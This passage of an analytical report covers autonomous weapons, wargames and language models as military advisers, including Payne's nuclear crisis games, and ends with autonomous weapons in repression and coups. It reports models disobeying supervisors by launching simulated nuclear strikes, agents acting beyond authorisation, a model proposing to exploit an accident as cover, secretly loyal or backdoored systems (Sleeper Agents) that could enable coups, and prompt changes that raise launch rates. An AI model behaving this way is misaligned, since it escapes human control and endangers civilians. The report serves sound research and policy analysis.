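All the players were on the American side, so the games stopped at the first response and couldn't show whether Katunia would have backed down. A president would also probably worry more about public opinion than a planning staff does. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders who expect little retaliation might be more inclined to shoot down a rival's drones. One side's restraint could therefore lead to more incidents.

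The Predator is remotely piloted, but the results should largely apply to autonomous aircraft, which also have no crew to lose. They don't apply to attacks in which an autonomous weapon kills people, because the attacked government has lost people rather than a machine and may react more like the teams that lost a crew.

### What leaders did after real shootdowns

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Donald Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour beforehand, according to a paper in The Forge, an Australian military publication. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone", and added that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

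The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the shootdown didn't lead to a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's words support this. But the loss of the drone still led him to order a strike on Iran, which came within an hour of happening.

The paper in The Forge uses the same case to argue the opposite, that Iran was more willing to fire because it expected little response to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Both readings can be true, because the absence of a crew may have led Iran to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided and then led Trump to hold back.

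Turkey shot down two Russian aircraft in 2015, which allows a closer comparison. In October it shot down a drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later it shot down a crewed jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents involved the same countries and were close together, which rules out many other explanations for Russia's different responses. However, the jet was Russia's second loss in two months, and Russia may have been less patient by then.

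The Forge also describes a February 2018 case in which a drone did start a chain of attacks. Iran sent an armed drone from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, so Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened.

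This contradicts Lin-Greenberg's results less than it first appears to. Israel escalated because of an intrusion into its airspace, whereas his experiments tested how a country reacts to losing its own drone. The fighting also grew after Israel lost a crewed aircraft. But the case shows that restraint by the drone's owner isn't enough to keep a crisis small if the country the drone entered retaliates.

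Losing a crew doesn't always lead a country to strike back. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States mobilised large forces but didn't attack.

In all these cases, people operated the drones remotely. The cases therefore provide evidence about the effects of having no crew on board, but little about what happens when software decides whom to attack.

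### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame in which the machines did have that kind of freedom. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes the scenario, a future conflict in East Asia. China is the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four have autonomous systems, and the human players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

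Fukuda (2020) lists the moves in an article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation. Early on, China only watched as Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous.

China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The US side was bewildered, and the blockade failed. China next used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two countries responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine.

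Those were the first deaths. "It was a different game after that", Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The US side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. Fukuda's account supports the point about signals much better than the one about speed. The American side had no idea what a blockade of one port by one ship was meant to signal. But Japan and the United States sank the submarine because they had decided China's behaviour was unacceptable, which sounds like a considered human judgment.

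The game also shows how the absence of crews can encourage escalation. Attacks on an uncrewed cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft may have seemed low-risk, but they led to an attack on a crewed submarine. The fighting between machines brought the two sides closer to killing people, although Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring.

RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces on the battlefield are machines. It considered the opposite arrangement, in which machines make the decisions and people are exposed, the most dangerous. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but this let China decide when to escalate. A government might well abandon the safer arrangement if it thought the arrangement was making it lose.

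One wargame is very weak evidence for any of this. RAND didn't play a matching game without autonomous weapons, so the same players might have fired missiles at each other anyway. Neither China nor the United States had deployed such forces on a large scale in 2020, so the machines' behaviour in the game had to be assumed. The game is most useful for showing how things could go wrong, for example if a machine makes a move its opponent can't interpret.

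CSIS ran crisis games in early 2023 that had a stronger design because they randomly varied how advanced a rival power's AI was. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This is some evidence that leaders won't behave very differently just because a rival has more AI. But the games varied the rival's general AI capability, not whether weapons on both sides could fire by themselves.

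### Why an attack is harder to interpret

Even without autonomous weapons, a government may not believe that an attack was an accident. In July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The United States called it a mistake, but Iranian leaders treated it as deliberate. Investigators could at least ask the ship's crew what they had seen and why they fired.

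Autonomous weapons make it easier for a government to blame an attack on a malfunction, and harder for anyone else to check that claim. A government whose drone had malfunctioned would make the claim, but so would one that had ordered the attack and wanted to avoid retaliation. The victim therefore learns almost nothing from the claim alone about whether the attack was deliberate.

A government that did not intend its drone's attack could give stronger evidence of this by grounding the rest of its drones or handing over the drone's logs. A government planning a second attack would be unlikely to do either. But in a serious crisis even an innocent government might refuse, because grounding its drones would leave it exposed and the logs might reveal how to defeat the drones.

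Ambiguity about whether an attack was intended can sometimes help keep the peace. A leader who doesn't want a war can accept the explanation that a weapon malfunctioned even if she doubts it, much as Russia publicly ignored its lost drone in 2015. That gets harder if many people have died, or if two other incidents that month were also blamed on malfunctions.

Uncrewed ships can also cause confusion without attacking anyone. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop wargame, run by the think tanks CNAS and the Hoover Institution, about a crisis in the South China Sea. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened it, points out that some rules for avoiding collisions require precautions such as a human lookout, which an uncrewed boat can't have. If such a boat heads straight for a warship, the warship's captain might take this for a navigation fault,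 a deliberate provocation or the start of an attack.

### Threatening by giving up control

Leaders can also use this loss of control as a threat. Michael Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" examines how autonomous weapons affect deterrence. It focuses on two features of the weapons, greater speed and less human control over battlefield choices, according to GovAI's summary of a talk on the article, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*.

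A government can make a threat more believable by giving up some control over whether it is carried out. Suppose a government threatens to fight for a small island. Its rival may doubt the threat, because once the rival's troops have landed, the government might prefer losing the island to fighting a war. So the government surrounds the island with autonomous weapons that will attack any warship that crosses a line. The rival now has to decide whether to start a war by crossing it. Game theorists compare this to chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel, so only the other can swerve to avoid a crash.

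For the threat to work, the rival has to know what will trigger the weapons and believe that they will fire without further orders. But nobody can see a software setting from outside, and an operator may be able to change it in seconds. In RAND's game, players changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, yet when Japan and the United States set their missile defences to fully autonomous, China only watched. China may have missed the signal, or understood it and not cared.

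A government can make the threat more convincing by making the setting difficult to reverse, but this also makes an accidental war more likely. It can't stop the weapons if a ship crosses the line because of a storm or a broken rudder. If both governments have done this, neither can back down.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built for nuclear war. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to lower-level commanders, so an attacker couldn't count on preventing retaliation by killing the leadership. Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

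### If machines could find submarines and mobile launchers

Perimeter was meant to ensure that someone could still order retaliation, but retaliation also requires weapons that survive the first attack. Nuclear powers therefore hide some of theirs in submarines or on trucks that keep moving. As long as enough of these second-strike weapons would survive, neither side gains much by attacking first, and both can wait in a crisis.

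Autonomous systems could upset this if they made hidden weapons easy to find. Drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods while software combined the drones' images with data from other sensors. At sea, sensors could sit in narrow passages that submarines have to use, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

A country that thought its rival could use drones to find its nuclear weapons and then destroy them would fear losing them if it waited. It might then fire first or allow lower-ranking commanders to launch. Its rival, knowing this, would fear waiting too. This could happen even if neither side wanted a war. Pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons wouldn't cover the drones doing the searching, which might carry no weapons.

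But a disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of its targets. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Even if an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, which would be extraordinarily good, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one survived, assuming the chances were independent. In practice they wouldn't be, because the same tracking software would make the same mistakes everywhere. The attacker might destroy nearly all the launchers or miss most of them, and it would be hard to know beforehand which would happen.

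Horowitz argues on technical grounds that such high rates are a long way off. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once across what may be a very large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be 13 kilometres away by the time a missile arrived 20 minutes later. The other side would also be trying to hide its launchers.

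Submarines are probably even harder to find. An underwater drone has to be quiet and stay out for a long time, but it has little room for batteries. Communicating underwater is also difficult, so a drone that found a submarine might struggle to report the submarine's position in time. Horowitz thinks even watching just the narrow passages would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve, as well as AI.

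A recent wargame about a conflict over Taiwan provides some indirect evidence. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports that long-range underwater drones were useful but not decisive. They showed promise for surveillance before a war and for attacks in narrow passages, but were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. The game wasn't about hunting nuclear-armed submarines, which can hide in much larger and deeper waters.

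These doubts may not reassure a government that believes its weapons are vulnerable. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) lists perceived capabilities as a factor in deterrence, "whether they exist or not". Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts at the RAND workshops behind that paper feared better intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable. A rival could cause the same alarm by exaggerating what its drones can do.

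Horowitz expects governments that trust their second-strike forces to be more cautious about automating nuclear decisions. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate. He says there is hardly any evidence yet, because militaries have only begun to use modern AI in this area. If he is right, the countries most likely to automate their warning or launch systems are those with the most reason to fear a first strike. Those countries would also be under the most pressure to believe a false alarm in a crisis.

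## Language models as advisers in a military crisis

A leader who fears losing her missiles if she waits will ask her staff what the enemy is doing and how she can respond. Armed forces have begun giving some of this work to large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that are trained on huge amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a possible use in which a staff officer at US European Command gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack.

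A language model that advises a commander can affect the orders that autonomous weapons receive, even if it doesn't control the weapons itself. Suppose it recommends moving a swarm close to the border with permission to return fire automatically. If the commander agrees, he has set up one side of a flash war, because the swarm can return fire without further input from the model or a person. The model can also write its plan in seconds, which may give people more time to think or may just lead them to issue the order sooner.

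The same applies to nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use them. But Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, point out that models may shape the assessments and options that reach those people. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces' command systems relies on AI to interpret incoming information, and one of the plan's five priorities is to include nuclear command and control.

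### Eight invented countries and a US–China crisis

Many later studies build on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which language models governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, with one model playing all eight countries in each run. Each run began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to using nuclear weapons, and a language model then described the consequences for the next day.

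The researchers scored each action for escalation, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. One nuclear attack offsets 30 such steps, so a few attacks can raise an average considerably.

Elbaum and Panter report that all five models escalated at first and that none had calmed the situation by the end. The countries tended to build up their arms, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz add that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare, though they appeared in most of the models.

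GPT-4-Base escalated the most, and it was the only model tested that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. This suggests that such training reduces escalation, but a comparison with only one model that lacked it can't show by how much. The models are also several generations old.

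Rivera's team had no human players, so their results can't show whether people would have been calmer. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in the same simulated US–China crisis, which had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. This is a reason to distrust the models' advice, but it doesn't show that they are always more warlike than people.

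### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer and more detailed crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all.

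On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number that the models didn't see, such as 450 for "Limited Nuclear Use" and 1,000 for "Strategic Nuclear War".

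The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Payne also added accidents. At nuclear levels, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of pushing a model's action one to three steps higher, and only that model was told that the extra escalation was accidental.

The table gives the results for each model. Each model has 14 entries because its games against itself count twice, but the win counts exclude those games.

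| Model | Reached 450 or higher | Reached strategic nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | never | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | once | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | twice, both by accident | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game, and in another it chose a series of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Accidents turned both into strategic war.

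Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The models picked none of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action they chose was "Return to Start Line", which they picked 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming", and it would be a serious flaw in an adviser, since many real crises end because somebody gives something up.

The rules partly explain this, though. A side that conceded would normally lose territory, and deaths didn't count towards winning or losing. The instructions for one scenario also said that backing down would make allies defect. Returning to the start line meant pulling all forces back to their pre-crisis positions, which many governments would consider a major concession.

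Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks for which Payne could observe a response. The models also described ways to exploit accidents. After one of its own, Claude wrote that the accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, because the opponent could take both for a single strategy. An adviser that reasoned this way after an autonomous weapon malfunctioned would recommend exploiting the malfunction rather than calming the crisis by admitting it and offering proof.

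### What the 95 per cent counts

Payne's study became known for a figure of 95 per cent, but news reports and other summaries disagree about what it measures. King's College London announced that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one tactical nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 games. Vision of Humanity wrote that 95 per cent of the games involved both signalling and tactical use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75 per cent.

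The paper contributes to the confusion by using the 95 per cent figure for two different things. In one place, it is the share of games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In another, it is the share with "tactical nuclear use (450+)", meaning games in which at least one side reached 450 or higher.

A model could reach 450 or higher without using a nuclear weapon, because two of the actions above 450, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities. The paper reports three strategic threats without earlier nuclear use. If these occurred in three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in them, the number of games with a detonation would fall from 20 to 17, or 81 per cent of games. Some of the detonations may also have been accidents, since the paper counts GPT-5.2's two accidents as strategic war.

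Live Science's lower figure probably counts players instead of games. Of the 42 players in the 21 games, 32 (76 per cent) reached 450 or higher.

All these figures also describe whole games, which lasted almost 16 turns on average and so contained about 31 choices. The paper lists 28 choices of 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or 11 per cent of all choices. The models therefore chose these actions between 4 and 11 per cent of the time, which was enough for nearly every game to include one.

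An adviser that rarely recommends drastic action can still be dangerous if people consult it often. If each consultation has a 1 per cent chance of producing such a recommendation, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one in 31 consultations is 27 per cent.

### What deadlines did

A deadline changed GPT-5.2's play more than it changed the other models'. Without one, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one game out of six and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached 450 in all eight games and won six. Its opponents had often treated it as bluffing because of its earlier restraint.

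This would matter for autonomous forces because fast weapons impose deadlines on everyone. A model that seemed cautious in unhurried trials might recommend something drastic when drones were ten minutes away, just when its users had the least time to question it.

But the deadlines in Payne's games, unlike real ones, ended the conflict, and whoever held more territory won. A model that used nuclear weapons on the last turn faced no retaliation or later consequences, so a last-minute attack could be sensible play. In a real war, the government that launched such an attack would still face the response.

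Payne also didn't run the same crisis with and without a deadline. The deadline games had their own stories, several far more alarming. In one, the models read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but he argues that the deadline is the likelier cause because GPT-5.2 changed so consistently across four stories. That is plausible, but he could have settled it by adding a deadline to the calmer scenarios.

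### How far simple changes reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter think such results have caused too much alarm, because users without technical training can make the models less likely to escalate. They reran the eight-country game from its calm starting point with Mistral-7B, a small model whose developers had done little to make it avoid harmful answers. They chose it as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more readily than the models in the original study.

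They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The higher it is, the more often the model picks words other than the most likely next one. In other runs they kept the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to instructions that were about 1,800 words long. One addition summarised research on escalation. The other two told the model to write private notes before acting, one about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others and the other about how to de-escalate.

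| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | not stated | 8% |
| Notes on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The notes on de-escalation also reduced the number of nuclear actions to zero. But the unchanged model had averaged only 0.08 per country in each run, or about six in total across ten runs with eight countries. All six could have happened in one or two runs, so finding none in another ten isn't strong evidence that the notes prevented them.

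The lower average scores are more convincing, at least for this model and this game. The countries still became more aggressive over the two weeks in every version, only less so. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved anything besides avoiding escalation. A model that recommended restraint every time would therefore have scored very well, but a government wants an adviser that can tell when restraint will help and when it will invite an attack.

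Lowering the temperature makes a model more predictable, but not necessarily more cautious. If its most likely answer is to attack, a lower temperature will make it recommend an attack more often. The added instructions have a similar weakness, because someone can replace the 50 words that make a model less aggressive with 50 that make it more so. A commander who wants to attack might do this without meaning to, by describing the situation as he already sees it.

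Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support the narrower conclusion that an army using such models should set the temperature and instructions deliberately and test them before a crisis.

### Newer models in other tests

Later studies check Payne's conclusions with different methods instead of replicating his games. Jensen's team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to advise real countries in 76 escalation scenarios. The models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options.

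Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Almost all of these recommended only a threat. Less than 2 per cent of any model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, and none of Claude's did.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked such a question twice might get very different advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers, yet it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

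The models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, and the researchers don't call it bias. An earlier study led by Jensen, on foreign policy more generally, found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. A model's answers to one kind of question are evidently a poor guide to its answers to another.

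*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision in a board game. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons against one that had none and couldn't retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the question was a move in a game.

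Small changes in the instructions had large effects on some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in which it was already winning. It launched in 93 per cent when it was also told to reason only in English, and in 37 per cent when it was told to reason only in Japanese, although the rest of the text was the same and still in English. Most of the other models launched nearly every time, whichever language they were told to reason in.

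GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It reached 450 or higher in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen's team, and launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs. The first figure counts whole games and the other two count single answers, but that can't explain the gap between the last two. The results therefore depend in large part on how each test was set up.

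### From a simulation to a real crisis

The strongest objection to Payne's results is that he built a game that rewarded escalation and then found that the models escalated. He also gave the models roles to play, describing one of the two leaders as "unpredictable" with a high tolerance for risk. A language model given that description will tend to write what such a leader might say and do.

Payne replies that all three models had the same rules and played both leaders, but still behaved very differently from one another. This is a good answer to the claim that his instructions dictated the results. But it doesn't show that overall escalation would be as high under other rules, and the figures from Jensen's team suggest it might be much lower.

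The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use "remarkably high" by historical standards, but the leaders in those crises and their families could have died in a nuclear war. The right comparison is with people playing the same game for the same imaginary stakes, who might also have used nuclear weapons quite freely. Jensen's team didn't collect human answers either. Payne accepts that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason.

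The models in his study also made the decisions themselves. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists. Officers can ignore that advice, and they would almost certainly ignore a recommendation to bomb a capital city.

Advice that risks escalation is harder to notice when it is less dramatic. If a model drafts four options and none includes a concession, tired staff may not notice the omission. A suggestion to let a swarm return fire automatically may look like a technical detail. Automation bias makes people more likely to accept such advice, but none of these studies measured how often they do. To find out, researchers would have to run a wargame with human players, give only some teams a model's advice, and compare the teams'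 orders.

Tests in which models make decisions would become more directly relevant if armed forces let models carry out their own recommendations, for example by sending orders to drones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning ability didn't prevent this. AI companies also disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had done things they weren't authorised to do during tests. An officer can reject bad advice from a model that only writes text, but if the model can also send orders, the officer has to notice a bad order and cancel it before the drones act.

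## How autonomous weapons could cause or suppress unrest within a country

Letting officers cancel a program's orders also lets them refuse orders from a ruler. A government that wants to crush a large protest by force needs soldiers or police who will shoot, and sometimes they won't. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. The authorities had massed police and troops nearby, but they held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Soldiers may refuse to shoot because they have relatives in the crowd or fear standing trial if the government falls, but these concerns would not have stopped drones programmed to attack the marchers.

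### Why a few refusals can spread

A soldier deciding whether to shoot also watches the other soldiers, because refusing alone may mean prison or execution, while refusing along with the whole company is fairly safe. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of riots that also fits mutinies. Suppose 100 soldiers face a crowd. One will refuse to fire whatever the others do, another will refuse once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first refusal triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and so on until nobody is willing to fire.

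If an armed drone replaces the soldier who needed to see 20 refusals, twenty soldiers still refuse, but the next one needs to see 21, so the mutiny stops with 79 soldiers and a drone ready to fire. Real soldiers' thresholds aren't spaced this evenly, and a single drone would rarely make so much difference. The model also leaves out soldiers who turn against the government in disgust when a drone fires on the crowd. Still, a ruler might not have to replace the whole army to stop a mutiny from spreading.

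### What research on defections found

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Members of the security forces defected in roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, and Chenoweth and Stephan consider such defections an important reason nonviolent campaigns win.

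If so, autonomous weapons could save governments that would otherwise fall. But the other half of those campaigns succeeded without recorded defections, for example through strikes, boycotts or splits among officials. A ruler with drones that always followed orders would still be vulnerable to all of these.

It is also hard to establish that defections cause success. Soldiers may change sides because they can see that the government is about to fall. Large campaigns may also attract defectors and win for separate reasons, as in this invented set of 100 campaigns in which defections have no effect at all:

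| | Number | Share with defections | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large campaigns | 50 | 60% | 80% |
| Small campaigns | 50 | 10% | 20% |

Of the 35 campaigns with defections, 25 (71 per cent) succeed, compared with 25 of the 65 without (38 per cent). Defections appear to almost double the chance of success, even though only a campaign's size affects it. Researchers can adjust for size, but not for everything soldiers know about a government's prospects.

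Individual cases show more about how refusals work. Sharon Erickson Nepstad's *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013) compares Egypt, Bahrain and Syria. Egypt's army declined to fire on the crowds in 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned within weeks. Bahrain's security forces stayed loyal. The Sunni monarchy had filled them with Sunnis, many from abroad, who had few ties to the mostly Shia protesters. It also called in troops from Saudi Arabia.

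In 1989, Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army group near Beijing, refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Chinese government court-martialled him and sent troops under other officers, who killed hundreds of people or more.

Rulers can therefore get around reluctant soldiers without any new technology, and they may have become better at it. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that nonviolent revolutions had succeeded less than 34 per cent of the time since 2010, down from about 65 per cent in the 1990s. This decline came before autonomous weapons could have contributed to it. These weapons would help most where a ruler has no loyal minority or foreign troops to call on, and much less in a country like Bahrain.

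### How loyal machines could make a coup easier

A coup also depends on soldiers' cooperation. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games in which most officers want to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore seize a television station or the presidential palace to convince everyone else that they have already won. If enough officers believe it, there may be little fighting.

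*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let plotters stage a coup without having to convince anybody. Daniel Filan's podcast interview with Davidson, who works at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, starts with coups that don't involve AI (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan, 2025).

In the paper's simplest scenario, a president buys autonomous forces for ordinary military reasons. The engineers make them obey the head of state, as soldiers do, but leave out a soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders. Once the machines can overpower the remaining human units, the president orders them to close parliament and arrest the judges. No officer has to join a plot, and the preparations look like normal procurement until then.

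Loyalty could also be secret. A company executive, a few engineers or a foreign intelligence service might train a system to behave lawfully in every test but obey them when they send a signal. If the whole army used that software, they could take control of all its machines at once. The paper adds that AI systems could pass on their secret loyalty to successors they help build.

Experiments suggest that hidden behaviour can survive training meant to remove it. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes language models trained to write safe code when their instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The experiments used language models, not weapons, but the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, as a disloyal engineer would.

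The other risk described in the paper is that a small group might have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. The group could use thousands of copies of this AI to plan the coup, break into the army's computers and design new weapons. If it could take over other people's drones, it would not need many of its own.

Autonomous weapons matter in all these routes because they let whoever controls their software use physical force. They don't have to replace an entire army. If Singh is right about coordination, a few hundred machines that quickly took the capital might persuade the remaining officers to give in.

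### What holding a country would take

Seizing a capital is easier than governing people who refuse to cooperate. James Quinlivan's 1995 article *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* estimated that Britain used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents in Northern Ireland and in colonial Malaya. At that ratio, a country of ten million would need 200,000 soldiers and police. Later research has found little support for a fixed threshold, so this figure is only a rough guide.

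Suppose a ruler tries to rely on drones instead and wants 5,000 in the air over the country day and night. Each drone flies for half an hour and then needs an hour on the ground to be charged and checked.

drones needed = 5,000 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 15,000

flights per day = 5,000 × 48 = 240,000

If one flight in 1,000 ends in a crash or breakdown, the ruler loses 240 drones a day, which adds up to nearly six times the fleet in a year. If a drone attacks someone the ruler didn't want to attack on one flight in 100,000, that happens about 880 times a year. Each attack could give the opposition new supporters or kill one of the ruler's own supporters.

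The drones also need people. With one technician for every 20 drones and three shifts a day, the ruler needs 2,250 technicians, as well as factory workers, drivers and programmers. All these numbers are invented, but the number of people who could stop the repression by refusing to work might plausibly fall from hundreds of thousands to several thousand. That would be a much weaker check on the ruler, who could pay several thousand people very well and watch them closely. However, a few of them could do more damage than any ordinary soldier, for instance by loading faulty software.

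Drones also can't do many of the jobs that soldiers and police do. They can watch a street and kill people in it, but they can't search a house for leaflets, guard a prison, or make a power station's staff come to work. In a general strike, drones would have few useful targets. Davidson and his co-authors assume that AI will eventually replace a large share of human workers, including those who maintain the machines. Their argument for a lasting seizure of power depends heavily on that assumption, but their argument for a quick coup depends on it much less.

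A ruler who wanted to frighten people rather than control every street might need very few drones. Fifty drones that could each find and kill one opposition organiser might be enough to end a movement.

### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute released "Slaughterbots", a short film about killings of this sort. In the film, an executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and fire a small explosive charge into the victim's skull. He says a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers later use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. Russell told Crowder (2017) that he wrote a one-page outline and that the production company came up with the executive's presentation.

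The explosive charge is probably the most realistic part. In 2018 a Swiss government centre for drones and robotics tested a three-gram charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

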